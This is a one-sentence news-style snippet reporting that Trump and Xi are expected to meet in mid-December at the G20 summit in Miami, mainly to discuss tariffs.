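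Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are likely to talk mainly about tariffs.
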